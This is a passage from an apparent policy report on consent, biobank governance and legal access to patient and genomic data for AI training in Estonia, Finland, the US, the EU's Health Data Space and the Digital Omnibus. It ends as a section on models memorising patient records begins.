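In exchange, donors got protections that a consent form cannot provide. The 2000 Act prohibited the use of the biobank for surveillance or as evidence in court. It also barred employers from collecting genetic data on their staff, and insurers from setting terms according to genetic risk. Because these bans are in a statute, they bind insurers that are not party to any contract between the biobank and a researcher. UK Biobank's promise about insurers, by comparison, depends on its own policy. The new bill also banned genetic discrimination, according to the parliamentary committee's summary, Riigikogu (2025). The draft added one exception to the ban on other uses, which would let the biobank help identify an unknown dead person if other methods have failed.

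A researcher who wants to use the data must now follow *Eesti geenivaramu põhimäärus* (2026), the regulation that governs the biobank. The researcher describes the project and its purpose, and the university assesses the application. An ethics committee must then approve both the project and the release of the data, and the researcher normally signs a contract with the university. The data are pseudonymised, and researchers analyse them in the biobank's secure data environment. The university can release a copy only if working there is technically impossible or impractical, and the copy must be equally secure. That exception could matter for AI, because a developer might argue that the environment has too few processors to train a large model.

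Companies are eligible because the 2000 Act defined a genetic researcher as any person, company or public body. The Act also allowed the university to charge for access. Permitted research includes finding medicines, assessing individual health risks and preventing disease. These purposes cover a model that predicts illness but not one that helps a bank assess borrowers.

The regulation does not mention trained models, but it allows the university to order anyone who holds donors' personal data to destroy the data at their own expense. A model would be covered if it contained personal data, which regulators have to decide case by case under the EDPB's 2024 opinion.

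### What an Estonian donor can undo

Under the draft Act, a donor who withdraws before the biobank first codes the sample and data can have everything destroyed. After coding, the donor can only demand destruction of the key that links the code to a name. The biobank keeps any sample of scientific value and the other data, and may refuse to accept the person as a donor again. It must also destroy the sample and data if someone unlawfully enrolled the donor or revealed their identity.

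Destroying the key protects donors against someone looking them up in the biobank's own files. It protects them much less against someone who has another sample of their DNA, because each genome is unique and the two samples would match. The donors' data also stay in research, including the training of future models, and without the key the biobank could no longer find a particular donor's data to remove it.

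The old Act exempted pseudonymised data from data protection rules if researchers processed them in sets covering at least five donors. Grouping five donors together does not make any of them harder to identify, and the French decisions on coded records show why this reasoning would be risky today. The 2025 draft instead applied Estonia's data protection law, with some exceptions.

When Estonia's biobank passed from a foundation to the University of Tartu in April 2007, people who had consented under the foundation had until 1 July 2008 to ask the university to destroy their samples and data. The 2026 regulation offers no such choice and brings all the older data under the new rules.

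The law also restricts what relatives can do. *Surnud geenidoonori andmete avaldamine ja väljastamine* (Õiguskantsler, 2026), a letter from Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, concerns a parent who wanted to know whether the children's dead father had been a donor. Their doctor thought his genetic data would help to investigate their heart problems. The biobank would neither confirm that he was a donor nor release any data, and the Chancellor found this constitutional. Only the donor can authorise such a disclosure, and only while alive. An heir cannot decide for a dead donor, partly because the data affect all the donor's biological relatives and an heir may not be one of them.

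Iceland's Supreme Court had also recognised that a person's data can reveal something about a relative, but it used this to let a daughter control her father's records. The Estonian approach better protects donors' own decisions, but it gives relatives who never consented no say in research that may reveal their inherited risks.

### Old samples and drug companies in Finland

Finland regulates its biobanks under the *Biobank Act* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, 2012), which is meant both to support research and to protect people's privacy and self-determination. According to *Biobank consent*, guidance from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, donors agree in writing that the biobank may store their samples, use them in biobank research, disclose the donors' personal data and combine those data with information from national registers. The biobank does not have to ask again for each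 project. Unlike Estonian donors, Finnish donors can modify their consent as well as withdraw it.

Under Finland's Biobank Act, hospitals and research institutes can transfer samples taken before the Act took effect on 1 September 2013 to a biobank without the patient's consent. Many of these samples had been kept after diagnoses or earlier studies. The patient must first be told of the new use and given a chance to refuse, but a public announcement is enough if contacting people individually would take unreasonable effort. Someone who never sees the announcement has no real opportunity to refuse, so for many of these samples the safeguard offers little protection. As with other old records, though, consent would have been hard to obtain.

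*Lag om ändring av biobankslagen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023) rewrote much of Finland's Biobank Act to fit the GDPR, including several sections on consent.

FinnGen, a research project led by the University of Helsinki, shows how companies use this system. It began in 2017 and combined genetic data from Finland's biobanks with national health registers for about 500,000 people, roughly 9 per cent of the population. Some of the samples came from the older collections. The Finnish state and international drug companies, including Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Sanofi, paid for the work.

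Company scientists and academic researchers analyse individual data in FinnGen's secure data environment. The companies do not receive copies of people's records, and only summary results can be taken out, such as how strongly a genetic variant is associated with a disease. The partners see these results first, and FinnGen publishes them about a year later. Taking out only summary results suits drug companies better than AI companies. A drug company may need only a list of variants linked to heart disease to choose a target for a new drug, but an AI company wants to take away a trained model, which, like Foresight, is much harder to check for personal details than a table.

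### Layered consent in All of Us

All of Us, an NIH programme that opened across the United States in 2018, aims to enrol at least a million people. Volunteers usually join online, where short screens and videos explain each part of the programme, and they answer questions that check their understanding before they sign. They decide separately whether to receive results from their DNA and whether to share their electronic health records, so someone can join and answer surveys without giving researchers access to those records.

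The programme offers volunteers new surveys and additional studies through an online account. Some of those studies require separate consent. Volunteers do not approve each research project, but they can look up a public list of projects and their aims.

All of Us divides its data into three tiers. Anyone can see totals in the public tier. The registered tier contains individual data from surveys, health records and wearable devices, with shifted dates. The controlled tier, which researchers need additional training to use, adds genomic data and the real dates of medical events.

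A researcher's institution must first sign an agreement with the programme. The researcher then completes training and accepts a code of conduct, after which they can start projects without committee approval for each one. This is faster than Estonia's system, but it relies more on the researcher's honesty and on checks after the work has started. A board can review projects that might stigmatise a group of people.

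The consent form tells volunteers that researchers may work for companies, including drug companies, and that volunteers will not share in any profits. Researchers have to work on the programme's online platform and may not download individual records. If volunteers withdraw, the programme destroys their samples and stops making their data available for new research, but it cannot recover information from research already under way or finished.

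### The NIH rule on generative models

NIH funds and holds many genomic data sets besides All of Us. Researchers who want the protected ones apply for "controlled access" and sign an agreement not to pass the data on. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) explains how this agreement applies to AI.

NIH counts a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including its parameters, as a "Data Derivative". This has three consequences:

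- Researchers may train a model only if NIH has approved that use of the data.
- They may share the model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved to use the data.
- They may not keep the model once the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project.

Researchers also may not enter the data into public AI tools, for example by pasting them into a chatbot.

The notice is awkwardly drafted. One passage lists training among the activities that may disclose data and so break the agreement, but a later one lets approved users continue training. The later passage is more specific and contains the rule that applies in practice.

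The rule is stricter than UK Biobank's policy because researchers cannot avoid the restriction by showing that their model leaks nothing. This protects participants when a researcher who wants to publish wrongly judges a model safe, but it also stops researchers from releasing safe models that other scientists could check. A company could hardly build a product on a model it has to delete when the project ends.

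NIH presented the rule as temporary. In May 2025, its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* asked for advice on preventing leaks while still encouraging innovation. In December 2025, NIH proposed a simpler version of its genomic sharing policy and a common policy on which data should have controlled access.

The notice applies to data under NIH's Genomic Data Sharing Policy and covers only generative models. It does not mention conventional risk scores, which researchers may calculate from the same data. All of Us has its own user agreements, so developers working with its genomic data may face other rules on models, and the notice may not apply in full.

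### The five collections compared

The table describes Iceland's database as the law planned it. Estonia's entry on withdrawal follows the 2025 draft.

| Collection | Who may train models | Companies | What participants are told | Whether data or models may leave | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 1998 Act | deCODE, as licence holder | deCODE only; others could buy its results | General publicity about the database and the opt-out | Database had to stay in Iceland; no rule on models | Full opt-out until June 1999, then new records only; later agreement to allow removal |
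| Estonian Biobank | Researchers approved by the university and an ethics committee | Yes, for permitted research | Purposes and rights set by statute, before signing | Data normally stay inside; no specific rule on models | After coding, the biobank destroys only the key |
| Finland and FinnGen | Researchers with an approved project, including FinnGen's partners | Yes | Broad research use; notice only for many old samples | FinnGen releases summary results; models depend on the project's terms | Donors can change or withdraw consent for future use |
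| All of Us | Trained researchers at institutions with an agreement | Consent allows it | Layered explanation, possible company use and a public project list | Individual records stay inside; models depend on the platform's rules | Stops new use, but not finished or current research |
| UK Biobank | Researchers with an approved health project | Yes, but no longer insurers | Broad health research; nothing about trained models | Records now stay on its platform; models may leave if they cannot reproduce or replace records | Three levels; no duty to retrain models |

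In every collection still operating, withdrawal mainly affects future research, and none gives participants a clear right to have their data's influence removed from an existing model. The NIH rule comes closest to a solution because it requires researchers to delete the model when the project ends, so the model cannot outlast participants' consent indefinitely. But a participant who withdraws in the first year of a project may have to wait several years for that deletion.

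### What the ethics standards require

The World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' associations, sets standards for biobanks and health databases in its Declaration of Taipei. Under the 2016 version, people can consent to uses that nobody can specify yet, but their consent is valid only if they are adequately informed about the collection's purpose and risks, who may have access, and how the organisation protects privacy and governs the collection. They must also be told about any commercial use and any transfer to other institutions or countries. An independent ethics committee must approve the collection.

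Iceland's database would not have met this standard, because most people would have been included without doing anything. The Estonian rules meet much of it but fit less well with another part of the declaration, which gives people the right to alter their consent or withdraw identifiable data at any time. One could argue that the data are no longer identifiable once the key is gone, but that is doubtful for a whole genome.

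The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which publishes ethical guidelines with the World Health Organization, also accepted broad consent in 2016. For samples and data left over from ordinary care, its guidelines allow an informed opt-out. Patients must know about the opt-out, receive enough information, and have a genuine chance to object and withdraw their data. Finland's transfer of old samples meets these conditions only for people the notice reached. CIOMS considers an opt-out unsuitable for research that carries more than minimal risk or uses controversial or high-impact techniques. An ethics committee might reasonably treat training a generative model on genomes as such a technique, although the guidelines were not written with these models in mind.

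Recital 33 of the GDPR, which explains the law but creates no separate obligations, offers similar flexibility. Under the recital, people may consent to "certain areas of scientific research", in line with recognised ethical standards, because researchers often cannot identify all their purposes when they collect data. It also provides that people should be able to consent to only some areas of research or parts of projects, as far as the intended purpose allows. Estonia's all-or-nothing rule is hard to reconcile with this selective consent. The rule's best defence is that the biobank is meant to be a general resource, which would be much less useful if every donor excluded different studies.

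The US Common Rule has included broad consent as an option since 2019. The consent form must describe the types of research, the information or samples involved, the kinds of institution that may receive them and how long they may be used. It must also warn people that they may not be told about individual studies, including ones they might have refused. If someone declines broad consent, a review board cannot later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable data, so the hospital has to record every refusal and check the record before each study. Hospitals can avoid this work by de-identifying the data or asking for an ordinary waiver, which leaves them little reason to offer broad consent.

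### The Havasupai samples

The main objection to broad consent is that people cannot make an informed decision about research nobody has designed yet. The dispute between the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, and Arizona State University shows what can go wrong.

In the early 1990s, researchers from the university took blood from members of the tribe, which had a high rate of diabetes and wanted help with it. The consent form was much broader, referring to the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. Many members of the tribe found this research offensive, and the work on migration contradicted their account of their origins. A member of the tribe learned of the research at a university presentation in 2003.

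The tribe and some of its members sued. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 people, returned the remaining samples and apologised. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent was valid.

The Havasupai participants remembered conversations about diabetes, while the researchers could point to the wording of the consent form. Better privacy protection, such as removing every name from the samples, would not have solved the problem, because the Havasupai objected to what researchers concluded about them as a people. A model trained on a biobank could cause the same kind of dispute if volunteers remember being asked to help cure disease and later learn that their data helped to predict criminal behaviour.

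Defenders of broad consent reply that participants are agreeing to a system that will decide about studies for them, with known limits, an ethics committee and a right to leave, rather than to each unknown study. They argue that someone can understand such a system without understanding the science, much as people appoint a trustee without knowing every decision the trustee will make. Carter and Prictor's "consent to governance" extends this idea by letting the community help write the rules.

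The best defence of broad consent is that people consent to a system of governance. If so, they should hear about significant changes to that system and have another chance to leave, which biobanks have not fully accepted. UK Biobank lost its independent council and loosened its access policy without asking its volunteers again. Estonia did better in 2007, when it let donors reconsider after a new organisation took over. Letting researchers train generative models and take them elsewhere is arguably as significant as a change of owner, because the models may then reproduce data that once stayed under the biobank's control.

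The right to withdraw also protects individuals better than groups. If one Havasupai participant had withdrawn, the researchers could still have drawn the same conclusions from the other samples. Consulting the community would address that problem more directly. All of Us formally consulted tribal nations in 2019, after it had begun enrolling people across the country.

### Dynamic consent in practice

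With dynamic consent, a biobank could explain an AI project when it is proposed and ask who wants to take part, so people would not have to consent in advance to unknown future studies. There is limited evidence that people would join more readily or change their choices often.

In *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (2017), Sanderson, Brothers and colleagues randomly gave 13,000 patients of American health systems one of three descriptions of a biobank. One let people choose the types of research, and the other two asked for broad consent, with either controlled or open data sharing. About 66 per cent said they would take part, and willingness did not differ between the groups. This suggests that offering more choice neither attracts nor deters many people. But the biobank was imaginary, and only 16 per cent of those invited completed the survey, so respondents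 may have been unusually interested in research.

People seem to value being asked. *Glad You Asked* (Ludman, Fullerton and colleagues, 2010) describes how an American study of ageing went back to 1,340 participants for permission to put their data in an NIH database, and 86 per cent agreed. In a follow-up survey, most of those who had agreed said it was important that the researchers had asked. The high rate of agreement suggests that broad consent usually reflects what participants want, but also that a biobank could ask again without losing most of its data. A biobank that never asks overrides the wishes of people like the 14 per cent who did not agree.

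The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011 and recruited more than 13,000 adults. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues describe the experience in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (2022). Participants set their preferences on an online platform and can change them later, while the researchers keep them informed and contact them for follow-up. The study shows that dynamic consent can work in a large cohort, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether broad consent would have recruited more or fewer people. CHRIS also recruited in a fairly small region where staff could meet people in person, which is much harder for a national programme.

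The workload depends mostly on how often a biobank asks participants for consent. Suppose a biobank with 500,000 participants approves 100 projects a year and asks everyone about each one, sending 50 million requests. If 1 per cent of requests lead to a question that takes staff five minutes to answer, the replies take about 42,000 hours a year, the work of about 25 full-time employees. The burden on participants may be greater, since they would receive about two requests a week and would probably soon stop reading them. If the biobank asked only about major changes, such as the first use of generative AI, each change would require one request per participant and about 400 hours of staff time to answer questions.

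A biobank would still have to decide how to treat people who do not answer. If it excludes them, the training data will under-represent people who are ill, old or rarely online. If it includes them, it is running an opt-out system. It could reasonably include them in ordinary analyses covered by the original consent, but require their active agreement before using their data to train a model that will leave its secure data environment.

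## The European Health Data Space and access by permit

From 26 March 2029, a company that wants European patient records to train an AI model will be able to apply to a public authority for them. If the authority grants a permit, hospitals will have to supply the data. The rules are in Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). While a biobank recruits volunteers, the EHDS covers records that hospitals and others already hold, and patients who object have to opt out.

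Each EU country must designate at least one health data access body to decide on applications, and name it to the European Commission by 26 March 2027. Private agreements can continue, because the permit system operates "without hindering or replacing contractual arrangements", according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Developers will be able to apply for a permit if a hospital turns them away, though those that already have a contract with a hospital may prefer to keep it.

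### What holders must offer

Health data holders must share their data. They can be public or private, and include hospitals, clinics, care homes, research institutions, registries and companies that develop health products. An AI company that makes diagnostic software may therefore have to share its own data with competitors. Individuals and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, are exempt unless their country decides otherwise, so many small GP practices may not have to share data.

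Article 51 lists 17 categories of data. Patient records, insurance claims, prescriptions, disease registries, biobank data and readings from medical devices are due from 2029. Holders have until 26 March 2031 to offer some of the others:

- genetic data and other molecular data, such as protein measurements
- data from clinical trials
- data from research cohorts and health surveys, once the researchers have published their first results
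- data on social, environmental and behavioural influences on health

A holder cannot refuse a request simply because the data contain trade secrets. It must tell the access body which parts need protection, and the body decides on the safeguards. The body must refuse access only if it cannot satisfactorily address a serious risk to those secrets.

Countries generally may not add their own consent requirement, but they may set stricter rules for genetic and other molecular data, biobank data and data from wellness apps. Estonia and Finland could probably use this exception to keep some of the promises they made to biobank donors.

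### Permitted and prohibited purposes

An access body may grant access only for purposes listed in Article 53, which reserves public health protection, policymaking and official statistics for public bodies. Companies can apply for access for scientific research, which expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". Under the GDPR alone, a company tuning a product on hospital data may struggle to show that this is research. The EHDS largely removes that difficulty because, under its preamble, access bodies should interpret research broadly and include privately funded work.

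Research that trains AI must still contribute to public health or to the assessment of health technologies, or ensure high standards of quality and safety in care, medicines or devices. It must also aim to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use the results. A model for planning hospital bed use might qualify, but a general chatbot trained on medical text would have a much weaker case.

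Under Article 54, even permit holders may not use the data to make decisions that harm people, to set insurance premiums or loan terms, to discriminate in job offers, or to advertise. They also may not use it to develop harmful products, such as tobacco or products designed to be addictive.

These bans restrict what applicants do with the data and do not exclude any type of company. An insurer could apply for a permit to study heart disease, which UK Biobank no longer allows insurers to do. The bans may also fail to cover later uses of a trained model. A developer could train an anonymous risk model under a permit and later sell it to an insurer, which would run it on its own customers' data. Because the insurer would not be using the patients' records, Article 54 probably would not stop it, though other laws might.

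### An application for intensive-care records

Suppose a Dutch company wants to build a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It needs intensive-care records from hospitals in the Netherlands, Denmark and Portugal. It can submit one application to the Dutch access body, which forwards it to the Danish and Portuguese bodies.

The company first has to explain what it plans to do and how patients would benefit, then justify the data it wants. A sepsis model needs each patient's heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs in chronological order, often hour by hour. It also needs data from patients who never developed sepsis, so that it can learn to distinguish them from those who did. The company could therefore defend a request for data on all intensive-care patients, but would struggle to explain why it needed their earlier psychiatric records.

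Access bodies cannot give any applicant patients' names, and they must supply anonymised data if that is enough for the applicant's purpose. The company would argue that anonymised data is not enough because its model has to follow each patient over time. If the access body agrees, it provides pseudonymised records and either keeps the key that identifies patients or leaves it with a trusted third party.

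The company must also show that:

- its staff have suitable qualifications, for example in health care or research
- it has safeguards against misuse and re-identification
- its processing has a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR
- the project has passed an ethical assessment, if national law requires one

The access body must also consider risks to national security, and it can attach further conditions to the permit. It must publish the application soon after receiving it, and its decision, with reasons, within 30 working days. This gives patients much more information than they had about the Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind or I-MED's with Annalise.ai, although they have to check the register to see it.

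Each country's access body may recognise a permit issued in another country but does not have to, so the company could get Dutch and Danish records but no Portuguese ones.

The limits for a single country are:

| Step | Normal limit | Limit with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals supply the records | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access body prepares them for the company | 2 months | Longer if the body says so |
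| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

The company would have all three sets only when the slowest country finished. Countries may also designate "trusted" data holders, such as a large hospital with its own secure data environment, which assess applications for their data and recommend a decision. The time limits for a decision under this procedure, which the Regulation calls simplified, add up to four months, one month more than the ordinary procedure allows without an extension.

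An American company with no European base would also need the Commission to find that the United States gives European applicants access on equivalent terms. Large technology companies could presumably apply through their European subsidiaries.

### Fees and the lawful basis

Access bodies may charge for assessing the application and preparing the data, and can pass on the hospitals' costs. Fees must be proportionate to the cost of making the data available, so a hospital cannot charge what the records are worth to the company. Countries may offer lower rates to universities, public bodies and microenterprises. The company receives an estimate before the permit is issued, and if it withdraws, it pays only the costs already incurred.

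Even with a permit, the company needs its own lawful basis under the GDPR, most likely legitimate interests. The EHDS provides the basis for the other organisations, since hospitals have a legal obligation to supply the data and access bodies perform a task in the public interest.

In the balancing test for legitimate interests, the company could point out that it never sees names, that its staff work under supervision and that the law prohibits harmful uses. Its argument would be weaker if it had asked for data it did not need. The access body checks the legal basis before granting a permit, whereas under a private agreement a regulator may see the company's reasoning only after a complaint.

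The EHDS helps the company more with the special-category condition. At present, the company would have to find a law permitting health research in each of the three countries, and those laws could set different requirements. The EHDS Regulation itself provides the safeguards that Article 9 requires.

The company becomes the controller for its work in the secure data environment, and the access body becomes its processor. The relationship is odd because the processor can revoke the controller's permit and exclude it from the EHDS for up to five years. Re-identifying patients, using the data for a prohibited purpose or extracting personal data can cost the company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

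### Training in a secure environment

Under Article 73, the company's staff can work on the records only in a secure processing environment. Only people named in the permit can enter, each with an individual login. The operator logs what they do and keeps records of access for at least a year. A permit lasts up to ten years, and the company can extend it once, by up to ten more. The access body must delete the data within six months of the permit expiring.

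Data from three countries may be held in three separate environments, which makes it awkward to train one model. If at least two of the countries ask, the Commission can provide a shared environment. Otherwise the company could use federated learning, in which a copy of the model trains in each environment and only the changes to its parameters are sent out. But those changes contain information learned from patients, so the access bodies would presumably have to check each transfer. Training can involve hundreds of transfers, and checking them by hand would hardly be practical.

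### What the company may take out

The company may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review each download request. As with Foresight, it is difficult to decide whether the trained model counts as non-personal data.

The legislators evidently expected models to leave the secure processing environment, because access bodies must report how many AI applications developers have built with EHDS data. But the Regulation contains no separate test for models. If the sepsis model is anonymous, the company can take it away and sell it. If someone could recover patients' data from it, removing it would amount to extracting personal data, which carries the higher fine. The access body therefore has to make the kind of assessment the EDPB described in Opinion 28/2024, and it may have little experience with it.

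The company would be wise to plan for this from the start. It could ask which attacks the access body wants it to test, keep some patients out of training for comparison, and store the results with the model. An access body that lacks the expertise to judge such tests might refuse every model or approve whatever the developer sends. Three bodies could also reach different conclusions about the same file. The Commission must set common requirements for secure environments by 26 March 2027 and could use them to address the problem.

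The company also has to publish its results within 18 months of finishing its work in the environment, although the access body can allow more time. If the model fails, other developers and doctors should be able to learn that. The Regulation requires "results or output" to be public but does not make clear whether this includes the model itself. A company would probably argue that a report on how well the model predicts sepsis is enough.

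### The opt-out and its exceptions

Anyone can opt out of secondary use under the EHDS at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their mind later. The opt-out covers pseudonymised records, whereas England's national opt-out does not cover them if NHS England regards them as anonymised. The EHDS opt-out also keeps people's records out of the statistics that access bodies produce on request.

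The Regulation provides only a general right to opt out of secondary use. It does not require countries to let someone accept university research but refuse commercial AI training, so a person who objects to one kind of project may have to withdraw from all of them.

Timing matters even more, because an opt-out does not affect permits issued earlier. If a Danish patient opts out the day after the sepsis company gets its permit, the company can still use that patient's records for up to ten years, and possibly longer if it extends the permit. The opt-out does not require the company to retrain the model afterwards. Countries can use the long gap between the start of the EHDS and the first permits to tell people about the choice, but only if they set up the opt-out early.

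A holder that no longer needs to know who its patients are does not have to keep their identifying details just to apply opt-outs. Someone who opts out might still have a coded scan available in an old research collection because nobody can tell which scan is theirs.

Countries may also pass laws that override the opt-out. To use this exception, an applicant must be a public body with public health tasks, or an organisation entrusted with such tasks or working for a public authority. It must also need the data for public health, policymaking, statistics or research of important public interest, and have no other timely and effective way to get them. The sepsis company could not use this exception for its own product, though it might if a health ministry commissioned the work.

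The opt-out applies only to secondary use under the Regulation. It would not by itself stop a hospital from sending a patient's records to a developer under a private contract that national law allows. Patients who opt out could easily assume they had stopped both kinds of sharing. Countries could prevent this misunderstanding by making one opt-out apply to both.

### Findata's experience in Finland

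Finland already has a permit authority, Findata, which began work in 2020 under a 2019 law on the secondary use of health and social data. Findata decides on applications to combine records from several organisations, then collects and links the records and makes them available in a secure data environment. Finnish law gives it three months to decide on a complete application, with a possible extension, much as the EHDS does.

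Finnish researchers have complained about long waits and high costs. They have to pay for the permit decision, the staff time needed to extract and link the data, and the environment where they analyse it. A drug company can afford this more easily than a doctoral student can. Some international projects also found it hard to combine Finnish records with data held elsewhere, because the Finnish records had to stay in an approved environment. The sepsis company could have the same problem with records from three countries.

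Findata's experience suggests that the legal time limits are a poor guide to how long an applicant will wait. The limits start to run only when the application is complete, and Findata depends on hospitals and registries to deliver their data. A low refusal rate would not show that a permit authority is lenient, because applicants may correct, narrow or withdraw weak applications before the authority refuses them.

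The EHDS should eventually produce better evidence. Every two years, each access body must publish the number of permits it issued and refused, its revenue from permits, and the average number of days from application to access. That average includes the time spent waiting for hospitals to supply the data, which a count of decisions made on time would leave out. The first full reports are likely in 2031.

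### Germany's 2024 Act and Italy's 2025 law

Germany and Italy already allow some training on patient records without new consent, ahead of 2029, but they differ in how easily a company can take part.

Germany's Health Data Use Act, in effect since March 2024, lets hospitals and other care providers reuse their own patients' records for research, quality improvement and statistics. They must pseudonymise the records, and anonymise them as soon as the purpose allows. A hospital could train a sepsis model on its own patients' records under the Act. But the Act generally does not let the hospital pass patients' personal data to an outside company, so it is of limited help to a developer that wants records from many hospitals.

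The same reform also let companies apply for data from Germany's national health research data centre, which holds pseudonymised insurance claims for most of the population. Applicants now qualify by their purpose instead of their type of organisation, and one permitted purpose is training and testing AI for health care. But claims record what insurers paid for, so they lack the hourly readings a sepsis model needs.

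Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, took effect in October 2025. It declares research to develop health AI to be of significant public interest when done by public bodies, non-profit organisations or recognised research hospitals. Private health companies can take part in projects with one of these partners. The partners may reuse patient data, stripped of direct identifiers, without further consent. They can inform patients through a general notice on a website, and must notify the Garante, which has 30 days to block the project.

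Under the Italian law, the sepsis company could work with a public hospital within weeks of notifying the Garante, much faster than the EHDS timetable allows. It would have to share the project with a partner that has its own reputation and duties to patients. The partner is a strong safeguard if it helps design the research, but a weak one if it only supplies the records. An EHDS permit lets a company work alone, while a public authority checks the purpose, the data and the exports. The Garante can also check a notified project, but the project goes ahead if the Garante does nothing for 30 days.

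Both national laws will still be useful after 2029 for projects outside the EHDS. Their conditions generally cannot restrict a company that applies through the EHDS, except through the stricter rules allowed for genetic data and the other protected categories.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. One new article would confirm legitimate interests as a lawful basis for developing and operating AI. Another amendment would let developers process health and other sensitive data that end up in training sets, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains.

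The member states changed their minds about the first of these. In April 2026 they opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that it was still missing from their draft in June. They restored it as Article 88bis in the position they agreed on 21 October, when Ireland chaired the negotiations.

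The successive texts treat health data as follows:

| Text | Health data in AI training |
|---|---|
| GDPR now | Needs a special-category condition, with no exception for AI |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | New exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets |
| Draft under the Cypriot presidency, first half of 2026 | Exception would not cover data collected through users' prompts; data that are too hard to erase must be protected from further use |
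| Council position, October 2026 | Exception only for incidental, leftover data; developers must delete what they find or, if they cannot, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
| Parliament | No position yet |

Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes the draft under the Cyprus presidency, and Cornelißen describes the October position. Under the October text, a developer may not collect health data deliberately and then rely on the exception. The exception would therefore not cover the sepsis company, which deliberately collects intensive-care records for its training set. It is meant for a company that trains a general model on web pages and finds that some people have written about their illnesses.

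Parliament's committees published a joint draft report in June. It largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The full Parliament could still disagree with the Council on health data.

The Council's text would also add Article 25a, which largely writes the *EDPS v SRB* approach to pseudonymised data into the GDPR. This could matter more to medical AI than Article 88bis, because a company that bought coded hospital records privately might argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. Processors could not make this argument, because the Council's text would keep them under the GDPR in every case.

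It would probably not help a company with an EHDS permit. The EHDS treats the user of pseudonymised records as a controller of personal data, even though the access body keeps the key. A later general rule on pseudonymisation might create some doubt about this, but the Council does not appear to have intended to remove permit holders' duties.

### The case for the changes and noyb's case against

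Supporters of the Omnibus want to make data law simpler and cheaper to follow. They promise savings of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said it would cut compliance costs and boost innovation (White). The law firm Noerr argues that Europe's appeal to business depends on real reform of data law, because the separate changes to the AI Act did too little (*Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

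There is also a good legal argument for Article 88bis. Many AI companies already rely on legitimate interests, but they cannot be sure that regulators and courts will accept this. Cornelißen notes that the new article would settle the question while keeping the balancing test. It would also give people the right to object and require protective measures for AI processing on any lawful basis.

In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities questioned the need for the article, saying the GDPR already allowed developers to rely on legitimate interests. If legislators kept it, the authorities wanted clearer rules on the balancing test, the right to object and transparency, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They also asked for a clearer limit on the exception for sensitive data.

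The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects much more strongly. It reads Article 88bis as a presumption that a company's interest prevails whenever it processes personal data "in the context of AI". The presumption would cover people who had never used the company's products, and things they wrote online decades ago. noyb dismisses the added safeguards because the GDPR already imposes them. It also complains that the Commission did not assess the effect on fundamental rights, and expects large American companies to gain most because they hold the most data. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reports that noyb's founder, Max Schrems, had warned of a data "land grab" a month before the vote.

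EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, likewise fears in *The Digital Omnibus* that large-scale reuse of data will be presumed acceptable. Latvia raised a different objection in comments circulated by the Council of the EU, arguing that an exception for sensitive data in a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. A hospital statistician who found stray health data in a file would have no such exception, although the risk to patients might be lower.

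noyb blames Germany, among others, for supporting the Council's text. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Part of Germany's complaint was that nobody had assessed the impact in advance, which noyb had also criticised.

The dispute over Article 88bis is about whether the balancing test would still stop any company from using personal data to develop AI. If a company must show in each case that its interest outweighs people's rights, the article mostly confirms current practice. But if regulators treat AI development as a sufficient interest in itself, noyb is right that the test would be much weaker. The reference to Article 6 supports the first, narrower reading, but courts would have to confirm it.

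noyb's criticism is weaker for hospital records, to which Article 9 would still apply, than for what patients write elsewhere. A company that copies millions of forum posts can be certain that some describe illnesses, even if it isn't looking for them. If the law counts those posts as incidental, people who describe their symptoms online would have less protection than patients whose hospital records enter the EHDS, and the EHDS opt-out would not apply to their posts.

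## Experiments on patient data retained in trained models

A company may not be allowed to sell a model, or take it out of a secure data environment, if the model still contains information about the patients in its training data. Experiments since 2024 have found such information in some models. Image generators have produced near-copies of patients' scans, and a language model has repeated names from hospital notes. Models trained on the coded records of hundreds of thousands of patients have revealed much less, though average results can hide a few patients who are badly exposed.

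Memorisation is a trained model's retention of particular training records, which it may reproduce. It is easy to confuse with ordinary medical knowledge. A model that predicts insulin for someone with diabetes is using a pattern common to many patients, but one that predicts a rare operation from an unrelated history may be reproducing a single patient's record. Researchers usually test for memorisation by comparing the model's performance on patients in the training data with its performance on held-out patients, whose records were not used in training. A model that does equally well on both groups is probably generalising.

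### Copies of scans from image generators

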